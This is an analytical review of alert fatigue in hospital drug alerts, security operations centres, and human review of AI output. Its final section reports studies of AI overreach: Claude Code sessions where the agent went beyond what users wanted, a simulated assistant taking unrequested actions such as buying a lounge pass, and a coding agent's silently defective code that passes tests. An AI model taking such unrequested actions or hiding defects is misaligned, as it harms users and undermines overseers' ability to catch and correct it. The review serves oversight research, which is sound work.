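For each of 382 cases in Park and colleagues' study, three clinicians read the patient's record and decided whether the alert suited the patient's condition and whether the doctor had responded well. Having both judgments makes it possible to calculate a miss rate.

| | Doctor followed the alert | Doctor overrode the alert | Experts could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
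| Alert was valid | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Alert was not valid | 8 | 340 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 93% of the 382 alerts. They wrongly dismissed 15 valid alerts, which is 3.9% of all alerts but 54% of the 28 valid ones. They also followed 8 of the 348 alerts that the experts judged invalid, a false-alarm rate of 2.3%.

These rates give a d′ of about 1.9 and a criterion of about 1.0, so the doctors could tell valid alerts from invalid ones fairly well but wanted a lot of evidence before acting. With 7.3% of alerts valid, the formula for the best criterion implies that they behaved as if missing a valid alert was less than twice as bad as following an invalid one. For some drugs, that ratio is surely too low.

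The miss rate is uncertain because only 28 alerts were valid, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36% to 71%. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, left out drug interactions, and sampled nearly equal numbers of logged overrides and logged acceptances, so the cases don't represent the department's alerts as a whole. The three experts often disagreed at first, particularly about the doctors' responses, on which their agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They settled most of these cases through discussion, but another panel might have classified some differently.

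The result also depends on what counts as a valid alert. Park and colleagues required the alert to be relevant to the patient and helpful to the doctor. Van der Sijs and colleagues call an alert appropriate if it is correct and current for the patient, even if no one would find it useful. Under this second definition, a doctor can be right to override a valid alert. In one study they reviewed, experts agreed with 95.6% of doctors' overrides of valid alerts.

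### Harm after overrides

Van der Sijs and colleagues report that three of the early studies tracked patient outcomes after overrides, and that adverse events followed 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of these studies also assessed whether the events were preventable. One found preventable events after 0.8% of overrides, and the other found none.

Wong's later study in intensive care, cited by Masud and colleagues, found that adverse drug events were six times as common after inappropriate overrides as after appropriate ones. The people who scored the harm did not know which overrides the experts had judged inappropriate. But nearly all the events were only possible effects of the drug, and most were changes in heart rhythm on an electrocardiogram.

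The increase in harm after inappropriate overrides doesn't show how much harm inattention caused. Experts call an override inappropriate partly because the patient was at high risk, so more harm should follow these overrides even if the doctor thought carefully about the alert. The finding does give some reason to trust the experts' judgements.

### Overload and desensitisation

The remedy for alert fatigue is to show clinicians fewer alerts or simplify their work if the cause is overload, and to retire old alerts or change how they look if the cause is desensitisation.

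Ancker and colleagues looked for both in records from a network of clinics in and around New York City from January 2010 to June 2013. The 112 clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The team compared each clinician's acceptance rate with the amount of work (patients and visits per year), its complexity (patients' other illnesses and alerts per visit) and the share of alerts that were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already received the alert for the same patient that year. The team could not practically judge the relevance of more than a million alerts by hand, so it used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts.

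Clinicians who received more reminders per visit than the median accepted 15.8% of them, while the rest accepted 26.7%. After adjustment for other differences between clinicians, acceptance fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit and by 10% for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference, so the alerts themselves, or the complexity of each visit, seem to explain the lower acceptance better than a busy schedule does.

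A 30% fall in acceptance can cancel out the benefit of adding a reminder. If a clinician goes from three reminders per visit to four and accepts each 30% less often, the four produce about 7% fewer acceptances than the three did. The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit. On these figures, many clinics could not have got more done by adding reminders.

That calculation treats the association as causal, which the study can't establish because it compared different clinicians. Clinicians with sicker patients receive more reminders and may also have better reasons to decline them, and the adjustment for patients' illnesses was fairly crude. Overload also doesn't easily explain why clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted nearly twice as many reminders. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result reflects something they didn't measure.

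The drug alerts were little help in testing either explanation because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, so the acceptance rate could hardly fall further. However, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians in the same clinics to accept a drug alert, and the number of alerts does not explain that difference.

The effect of repeats can also be read another way, because a clinician who had a good reason to override a reminder the first time may have had the same reason when it appeared again. When clinicians had overridden a reminder the first time, they overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for the same patient, compared with 51.9% when they had first accepted it.

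The team followed six new reminders to test for desensitisation, and only one showed an early peak and then a fall. That reminder was about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. This is reasonable evidence that clinicians don't quickly tire of a particular new reminder. It can't rule out a general desensitisation to alerts, which would have set in long before the six were introduced, since the median clinician already received more than 4,000 reminders a year.

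Other studies cited by Ancker and colleagues support each explanation. Doctors' response rate to an alert asking them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitisation predicts. The most relevant evidence for overload comes from a review of interaction alerts for warfarin, a blood thinner, in which experts identified the inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. That study is more informative than most because it measured inappropriate overrides. However, van der Sijs and colleagues saw no relationship between the volume of alerts and the override rate across the nine early studies.

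In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, several of whom described becoming desensitised to alerts. They had read an alert carefully the first time, then learned to recognise it by its title or colour and dismiss it automatically. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but drifted back into the habit when nothing else went wrong. Ancker's records would not necessarily show this change, because an irrelevant reminder counts as declined whether or not the doctor read it.

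The interviews also show why an override rate is a poor measure of fatigue. Some doctors dismissed familiar alerts within moments and did not feel fatigued by them. Others found it tiring to read and interpret alerts properly, and an override rate would not reveal that fatigue.

### Matching responses to reliability

People may ignore alerts because they have learned how often the alerts are right. In laboratory research on alarms, the share of alarms that people respond to tends towards the share that are real. Craig proposed this kind of probability matching as a cause of the vigilance decrement, and Ancker and colleagues suggest that it may also explain how clinicians respond to reminders.

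Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell real alarms from false ones. Suppose 80% of alarms are real. A person who responds to a random 80% of them makes the right choice 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a person who responds to every alarm is right 80% of the time. Matching is dangerous when the alarm is unreliable. If only 7% of alarms are real and a person responds to a random 7% of all alarms, they miss 93% of the real ones.

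On this account, the override rate should settle near the share of alerts that are false, which is one minus the positive predictive value. The Seoul figures fit, since the experts judged 7.3% of the alerts valid and the doctors followed 5.5%. But the doctors were much more likely to follow valid alerts, following 46% of them and about 2% of the invalid ones. People who recognised every valid alert would also follow alerts at a rate equal to the share that were valid, so we can't tell from similar totals alone whether the doctors were acting from habit or good judgement.

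### Poorly specified alerts

Many researchers think high override rates mainly show that the alerts are bad. EHRIntelligence, a trade publication, reports a study in which doctors at a Boston hospital overrode all of about 42,000 kidney-related alerts. Experts judged that only 12.5% of the alerts recommending a dose change were appropriate, while 90.5% of the overrides were. Asking those doctors to pay more attention would have achieved little, because most of the alerts were not useful.

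The allergy alerts in Birmingham show how false alerts arise. Only 9.7% involved the drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for related drugs. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the ordered drug before, and in 52%, they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Many recorded reactions were side effects rather than allergies, such as nausea, which was listed in 16% of the overridden alerts that named a reaction. Masud and colleagues estimate that software could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts by using evidence of past tolerance.

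The estimate assumes that patients who received a drug tolerated it. Some may have reacted to it, and if a patient received the drug only before the allergy was recorded, a reaction to that dose may be why it was recorded. The lower figure avoids this last problem but still counts earlier overrides as evidence that later ones were safe, although some of the earlier ones may have been careless.

Some alerts are wrong because the rule behind them is faulty. *Why do users override alerts?* (Liu, McCoy and colleagues, 2024) describes an alert that advised emergency staff to give a patient insulin. Staff kept overriding it with comments such as "patient is already on insulin", and researchers eventually found that the software was missing some earlier doses. Another team trained a classifier to pick out informative override comments and used them to find malfunctions in 26% of a system's rules.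 The clinicians who wrote such comments had clearly read the alerts. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center left nearly 86,000 comments in a year, far more than anyone could easily review by hand.

Clinicians do seem to respond better to better alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The alerts had been screened to remove unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of those that remained. Experts reviewed 496 overrides from the 62 clinicians who overrode most often and judged 32% inappropriate, though that figure may not apply to other clinicians. Even so, a lower override rate can go with a larger share of wrong overrides, because screening removes many of the alerts that are easy to dismiss correctly. Measures that keep detection up include controlled attempts to prune alerts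 in this way.

Poor alerts explain only some overrides, because prescribers also appear to dismiss alerts without weighing them. If the Birmingham prescribers had weighed each allergy alert, they should have accepted noticeably more of those that named the exact drug or a life-threatening reaction. They overrode 98.7% of the exact matches and 98.5% of the alerts for life-threatening reactions, almost the same as the overall rate. Their most common stated reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", which doesn't fit an allergy warning well. Doctors at the hospital told the team that they often expected the alert and chose a meaningless reason, such as the default. In one early survey covered by van der Sijs and colleagues, 22% of general practitioners admitted to overriding interaction alerts without checking them.

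Doctors may well have learned the habit from false alerts, in which case the two explanations describe different stages of the same process. To test whether doctors would start reading alerts again if the alerts improved, Birmingham could suppress allergy alerts for drugs that patients have already tolerated. If prescribers still overrode nearly 99% of the remaining alerts, including exact matches in patients who had not taken the drug since their reaction, it would be hard to attribute the overrides to the alert rules.

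## Missed alerts in security operations centres

Security teams, like hospital doctors, receive mostly false alerts, but they also face opponents who can exploit this. A security operations centre (SOC) is a team that monitors an organisation's computer systems for intrusions and responds to them. Some organisations staff their own SOC, while others hire an outside firm.

### From a suspicious login to a closed alert

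Suppose someone logs in to an employee's account from Seattle and, less than two hours later, someone logs in from Moscow. Nobody can travel that fast, so a detection rule flags the two logins. The SOC's central software, a security information and event management (SIEM) system, gathers such detections along with activity logs and background information, such as known weaknesses in each machine. It links related events, raises an alert and gives it a priority.

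A first-line analyst then decides whether the alert is real, usually by following a written playbook. The employee may have used a virtual private network (VPN), which can make a connection appear to come from another country. If the analyst finds signs of one, they close the alert. Otherwise they escalate it to a senior colleague, who investigates further. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 staff in seven SOCs and found much the same process. Outside firms often have no authority to block anything, so they report the problem and the customer decides what to do.

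Security analysts work through a queue of alerts from systems they may not know, whereas a doctor who sees a drug alert knows something about the patient they are treating. One interviewee said that some customers' network diagrams were classified, so an analyst might never see them. Another described investigating a flood of unusual traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. The networking team sat next to the analysts but did not know the cause.

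Employers also influence how readily analysts escalate. Some SOCs judge analysts by how many alerts they close each day, which rewards quick dismissals. Interviewees described the opposite pressure at outside firms, where analysts feared fines or looking incompetent if they failed to report something. Two equally skilled analysts could therefore have quite different miss rates.

Attackers can exploit the habits of the analysts watching for them. *Cyber Vigilance* (Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues, 2016) describes how an attacker could flood a network with harmless traffic designed to set off the detectors. Analysts would dismiss these alerts easily, but real attacks would then make up a smaller share of the alerts they see.

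It is also harder to check whether a closed alert was a real attack. Pharmacists can compare an overridden drug alert with the patient's record, but a successful intrusion may leave no trace. Sawyer and colleagues add that analysts who pass alerts on to other teams seldom learn how the cases ended.

### Why most alerts are false

Because intrusions are rare, a detector's positive predictive value is low, as in the earlier example of faulty AI outputs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) calculated how low it could be at a small site with a few dozen computers. He assumed a million log records and two attempted intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting ten records, so the prevalence of intrusive records was 0.002%.

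Axelsson then calculated what share of alerts would be real if a detector never missed an intrusion. The share would be about two-thirds with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, but only about 2% with a rate of one in 1,000. The hit rate mattered much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alerts would still be real if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions.

If ten records count as one event, the less accurate detector raises about 100 false alerts a day. One person might manage to investigate all of them, but Axelsson worried that a security officer who kept finding nothing would learn to ignore the alerts, including the two real ones. Nobody had yet run experiments on this in intrusion detection, so he relied on research into power stations and other industrial plants. It suggested to him that most operators would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were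 false.

The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to events judged one at a time. A SIEM can hold back an alert until several suspicious events involve the same machine, which makes a false alert less likely. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees trusted these combined alerts more than those from a single tool, particularly when they had written the rules themselves for the network they protected.

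### What the 99% figure means

The "99%" in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' study is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measured rate. The analyst said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives". In a separate survey of 20 practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems produced an overwhelming number of alerts. One respondent said that about one in 100 investigated alerts was an actual threat, while another said 50 in 200.

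The figure isn't implausible, though. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) cites work from 2000 and 2003 that put the typical share of false alerts above 90%, and often as high as 99%.

Part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "false positive". Alahmadi and colleagues conclude that the 99% consisted mostly of "benign triggers", where the detector correctly finds what its rule describes but the activity is legitimate. For instance, an alert about an outdated version of Java is accurate, but a company may have good reasons to keep using that version. This distinction may also explain why *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that SOC staff did not consider false positives a major problem.

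Other alerts result from crude rules. One interviewee had a customer that sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alert. The analyst could not switch the rule off, because it might detect a real attack.

Analysts can instead add exceptions to a rule. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception suppresses every later alert that fits it, whereas a doctor's override normally affects one order for one patient. An attacker whose activity matches the exception will therefore go unnoticed.

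The number of alerts is easier to measure than the share that are false. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million network alerts collected from one SOC over four years, or about 79,000 a day. That total measures what the detectors produced. No team could read that many alerts individually, so it would be wrong to count every unopened alert as an analyst's miss.

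Surveys by security companies need even more caution. Urgent Communications' *Security Operations Center (SOC) teams* covers a survey by Vectra, which sells threat-detection software. Respondents blamed false positives for burnout and missed threats. Security Magazine reports from a 2022 industry survey that 79% of respondents had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day, and that 62% thought alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. These companies benefit if buyers think their current tools are inadequate. More importantly, an open alert may just not have been reviewed yet, and respondents can't count attacks they don't know they missed.

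### Experiments on false alerts

Layman and Roden tested whether people judge alerts less well when more of the alerts are false. They recruited 52 volunteers through a university's computing mailing lists, security office and courses, and excluded one who failed an attention check. The volunteers played junior analysts and judged alerts about impossible travel, like the Seattle and Moscow logins. They could look up typical travel times and advice in a playbook, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

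One group saw 25 real and 25 false alerts, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. In the table, precision is the share of escalated alerts that were real. The share of false alerts escalated is calculated from each group's average hit rate and average share of correct decisions.

| | Half of alerts false | 86% of alerts false |
|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 78% | 69% |
| Median hit rate | 83% | 86% |
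| False alerts escalated | about 28% | about 23% |
| Median precision | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The hit rates did not differ significantly, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference. With only seven real alerts, a single miss changed a person's hit rate by 14 percentage points. Everyone in a group also saw the same alerts, so one group's real alerts may have been harder than the other's.

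The larger number of false alerts shown to the second group could account for its lower precision. If that group had escalated the same shares as the first, 78% of real alerts and 28% of false ones, its precision would still have been only about 31%. Layman and Roden suggest that people who saw more real alerts may have become better at recognising false ones, or that people who saw few may have escalated more to be safe, but neither explanation is needed. The extra false alerts did waste the hypothetical senior analysts' time, but the drop in precision is not evidence that they impaired anyone's judgement.

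The second group also took longer, which would be surprising if they had begun to dismiss alerts automatically. They may have been working harder to find the few real alerts, or false alerts may take longer to judge. The experiment lasted less than an hour, so it can't show what happens after months of false alerts.

Attacks were much rarer in *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018), in which volunteers did simulated clerical work involving 300 emails. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages. They were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of prevalence, so going from 20% to 5% lowers accuracy about as much as going from 5% to 1.25%. At 1% each person received only three attacks, so individual scores were crude, but the result fits the low-prevalence effect in visual search.

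Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", because a filter that removes most attacks makes people more likely to miss the remaining ones. The filter can still reduce the number of successful attacks. If it cut the attacks in 300 emails from 60 to 3, a person who missed all three would still miss fewer than the six they would have missed at a 10% miss rate without the filter. But an organisation would be wrong to assume that its staff will catch the remaining attacks at the same rate as before.

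Layman and Roden think the two studies' results may differ because detection suffers only when real attacks are very rare. They also cite an experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which people practised on alerts that were real either 52% or 12% of the time, then judged a new set in which 32% were real. Those who had practised with the higher share caught more real alerts and raised fewer false alarms, which points to higher sensitivity rather than a different criterion. An analyst who rarely sees a real attack may struggle to learn what one looks like.

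### Forty minutes of network traffic

Sawyer and colleagues looked for a vigilance decrement in similar work. Their 24 participants watched rows of network addresses and port numbers move down a screen for 40 minutes. They pressed a key whenever the address and port in the top row matched an earlier entry in the same column. New rows appeared 8 or 16 times a minute, and 5% or 20% of updates contained a match. Each of the four conditions had six participants, and the table gives their average hit rate in each ten-minute period.

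| Updates per minute | Share with a match | Minutes 1–10 | Minutes 11–20 | Minutes 21–30 | Minutes 31–40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5% | 88% | 96% | 96% | 75% |
| 8 | 20% | 96% | 92% | 89% | 80% |
| 16 | 5% | 60% | 60% | 58% | 44% |
| 16 | 20% | 77% | 78% | 77% | 78% |

Overall, detection stayed near 80% for half an hour and then fell to 69%. This differs from Mackworth's clock test, where most of the loss came early. Sawyer and colleagues suggest that good pay and the belief that the task mattered to the Air Force motivated participants, but that participants eventually ran short of mental resources. They recommend 30-minute shifts, but the data only weakly support so specific a rule. In the first row, each of the six people had only four matches per period, so the drop from 96% to 75% means that together they found 18 matches instead of 23. The group with frequent updates and frequent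 matches showed no decline.

False alarms were below 1%, and the researchers did not analyse them, so the experiment can't distinguish a stricter criterion from lower sensitivity. A response counted as a hit only if it came within three seconds, so some of the later misses may have been slow responses. Slow responses would matter less to an analyst whose alerts stay in a queue.

Pace had a larger effect than time. People found far fewer matches at 16 events a minute, which counts as slow in vigilance research, than at 8. In pilot tests, they could not do the task effectively at 24. A pace that would be comfortable with lights or tones may already be too fast for reviewers who read dense material.

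Adding harmless traffic, as in the attack Sawyer and colleagues describe, would increase the pace and make real signals rarer. The group that faced both conditions had the lowest hit rate, averaging 56%. Working analysts can slow down and let the queue grow, but then a real alert may wait longer while the attacker continues.

### Alerts at Target in 2013

In late 2013, thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the US retailer Target, along with personal information on up to 70 million customers. *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, reconstructs the attack from press reports and expert analyses.

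The attackers entered Target's network on 12 November, reportedly with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to move card data out of the network. Target's new FireEye malware detector raised urgent alerts then, and again when the attackers updated their software on 2 and 3 December. Target's Symantec antivirus software had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. Card data began to leave the network on 2 December, so Target had about two days after the first FireEye alerts to prevent the theft. Target officials said they learned of the breach only when the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

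Alahmadi and colleagues, citing press coverage, add that Target's SOC in Bangalore noticed an alert and escalated it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. The first stage of human review therefore seems to have worked. According to the Star Tribune's *Target missed multiple data breach warnings, Senate report says*, Target's chief financial officer, John Mulligan, told Congress that security staff had evaluated some of the intruders' activity. By his account, at least some of the failure was a wrong judgement rather than an unread alert.

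Nobody has established why Target's team misjudged the FireEye alert. It had the generic name "malware.binary", and the Senate staff conjectured that the team might have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alerts frequently. The Senate report doesn't give the number of alerts the team received or the share that were false.

Without those numbers, the case can't provide a miss rate or show that alert fatigue was the cause. The team's mistake would be easier to understand if it had correctly dismissed 1,000 alerts with the same name that month than if it had received only ten. Investigators also chose the case because it ended badly, and the Senate doesn't report on similar decisions that did no harm. The case does prove that an organisation can detect an attack in time, escalate the alert and still fail to stop it. It also shows the drawback of judging alerts separately, since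 warnings from two different products about the same server are stronger evidence than either warning alone.

Target could have let FireEye delete the malware automatically, but its staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say SOCs commonly do this because they don't trust detectors enough to let them interrupt business.

### Checking an AI's triage

An AI system can take over the first-line analyst's work by closing most alerts and passing on the rest. Only two of the 20 practitioners in Alahmadi and colleagues' survey used tools based on machine learning. The survey is now a poor guide to how many SOCs use AI, but the interviewees' doubts about false alerts and unexplained decisions are still relevant to people who check an AI system's work.

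Someone has to look through automatically closed alerts for mistakes, because nobody outside the SOC will notice if software closes an alert about a real intruder. By contrast, if software deletes a file that someone needs, they will probably complain.

Suppose an AI system receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which 100 are real. It closes 9,500 of them, including five real ones. An analyst who rechecks 100 randomly chosen closed alerts each day will see a wrongly closed one about once every 19 days, and may then fail to recognise it. About 0.05% of the closed alerts are real, one-twentieth of the lowest prevalence in Sawyer and Hancock's experiment. Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* describes a bias towards "no threat" among analysts who see many false alarms, though it notes that researchers have seldom studied this outside the laboratory.

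A recent field study gives some idea of how well SOC staff could do such checks. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees real alerts from their own SOC and asked whether each indicated a security problem, and why. The employees were right 83% of the time but could hardly ever justify their decisions correctly. They may have relied on experience they couldn't put into words; 11 of the 20 respondents to Alahmadi and colleagues' survey said they did so more than half the time. Even so, someone who can't explain why an alert is false may struggle to spot a mistake in an AI system's explanation.

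The 83% combines decisions on real and false alerts, so it doesn't measure how many real ones the employees would have missed. It also suggests a problem with evaluating an AI system by how often it agrees with analysts. If analysts are right 83% of the time, a system that is always right will disagree with them on 17% of alerts, and so score lower than a system that copies all their decisions, including the mistakes.

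To measure errors, a SOC needs some alerts for which it already knows the answer. *SAIBERSOC* (2020) proposes injecting synthetic attacks and checking analysts' reports against them. Its test design compares two versions of a SOC that differ only in how many irrelevant alerts they show. The hypothesis was that fewer irrelevant alerts would help analysts identify attacks but would not affect how well they investigated the attacks they found.

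## What people reviewing AI output catch and miss

In 2026 several teams planted faults or dangerous actions in an AI system's work and recorded how the people reviewing it responded. Others studied approvals in real projects or asked developers about their habits. Those data are easier to collect but can't be used to calculate a miss rate.

### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic hired its 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in a test environment and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but didn't know on what.

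The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 harmful commands, or 13.6% (95% confidence interval about 12% to 16%). Anthropic's auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers' result measures misses directly but doesn't show what caused them. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts the testers refused, so nobody can calculate their sensitivity or criterion. If they refused 3%, as Claude Code's users do overall, their d′ was about 0.8. If they refused only 0.3%, it was about 1.65. Either value is low for commands that were supposed to be obvious, which suggests that many testers weren't reading the prompts. Some may have read the commands but not cared, since nothing of theirs was at risk.

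Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't give the number of testers behind either figure. But if testers never blocked more than 17% at any stage, at most about 300 of them can have seen the command after 50 or more prompts, because a larger group would have brought the overall rate below 13.6%. The 5% therefore represents at most about 15 refusals.

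The drop looks like a vigilance decrement. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly may get through more prompts and so make up more of the late group. Suppose careful testers block 32% of dangerous commands and hasty ones block 2%, however long they have been working. If half of the early group is careful but only a tenth of the late group is, the early group blocks 17% and the late group blocks 5%. The mix of testers would have to change drastically to explain the whole drop, but a smaller change could easily explain part of it.

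Even if individual testers did get worse, the study doesn't separate the effect of time on task from that of repetition, because Anthropic counted prompts rather than minutes. An experimenter could separate the two by putting the dangerous command at a random position and varying how quickly the prompts arrive.

The results also give some idea of how much human review adds to the classifier. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

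| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%). Chance alone would seldom produce so large a gap, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people to recognise too. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 6 more than the classifier stopped alone.

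Anthropic published these figures in an article announcing that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in a result that made manual review look poor. The study may also exaggerate how much people miss in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects. A programmer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, which could make the study understate how much they miss.

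The planted commands may also have favored the classifier. In an earlier evaluation, Anthropic tried it on 52 actions from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user said for permission. For instance, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant, but testers have little chance to use that advantage when experimenters have swapped in the command.

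Some of the 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do stop some dangerous actions in their own work. Anthropic wrote that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison measures how often sessions contained such actions, not how often review failed to catch them. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

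Claude Code's users refuse 3% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic takes this as evidence that users scrutinise plans more closely, and they may well do so. But plans also give users more grounds for objection, since a user can reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach. If 3% of commands and 60% of plans deserved rejection, users could be catching every bad command while accepting about a third of the bad plans. The difference does show that users don't simply accept whatever Claude proposes.

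### Unrequested actions in a simulated day

People did much better at stopping unwanted actions in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared three ways of granting permission among 113 people from outside the software industry, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the tasks and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.

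A hit rate of 59.6% and a false-alarm rate of 5.9% give a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7 for the whole group. The reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart moderately well, but they leaned towards approval.

Some of their misses may have been actions they were happy to allow. Yan counted an action as unrequested if the assigned task didn't call for it. But 30 of the 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would probably welcome. Only 7 let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the phone call, the group blocked about 68% of the unrequested actions.

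The difference between roughly 60% here and 14% in Anthropic's study is consistent with the low-prevalence effect. Nearly four in ten of the assistant's actions were unrequested, whereas a Claude Code tester might see one dangerous command after dozens of harmless ones. But the experiments differ in other ways too, so they cannot show how much rarity contributed. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and made only 18 decisions, spending about eight seconds on each. Yan did not measure how misses changed over the session, so the experiment provides no evidence about time on task.

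### Defects that pass the tests

Reviewers of finished work can miss errors even when they take their time. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with an error that made the supplied tests fail, and one with a silent defect, meaning that the code passed the tests but broke a written requirement or failed in an unusual case. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read, edit and run the code or question the agent, and they moved on once the tests passed and they were satisfied.

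Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39%. This figure also measures misses directly, though it slightly understates detection because participants recognised four more defects but failed to fix them.

In one task, a successful check had to test a refund. The agent was asked to write code that totalled a member's charges, accounting for refunds and cancellations, but its code ignored refunds. A participant who reran the supplied example or tested a cancelled charge would not necessarily notice the error. Anyone who tested a charge followed by an equal refund would get the wrong answer, because the balance should be zero.

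Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each defect. The table covers the 43 that remained unresolved.

| What the participant did | Unresolved defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
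| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants did nothing beyond the required tests in only 6 of the 43 cases. In most of the others, they checked something that could not, or did not, reveal the defect. Greater alertness wouldn't help someone who keeps rerunning an example that the faulty code handles correctly. These misses have more to do with not knowing what to look for than with lapses of attention. The results by skill level are consistent with this: beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

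Participants rarely knew when they had missed something. After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high after failures as after successes, so an organisation would learn little about which outputs to recheck by asking reviewers how sure they were. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat more informative, averaging 4.1 for resolved defects and 3.5 for unresolved ones.

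Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the defect and testing the repair, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes of checking would have revealed the missed defects.

Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. A vigilance decrement would have produced a fall. However, participants saw the results of their first three solutions between the rounds, so those who had missed a defect learned that code could pass the tests and still be wrong. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap in the questions. Participants made additional checks equally often in both rounds, but they recognised the defect in 31% of cases in the first and 54% in the second.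 Practice and feedback could have hidden any decline, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time on task.

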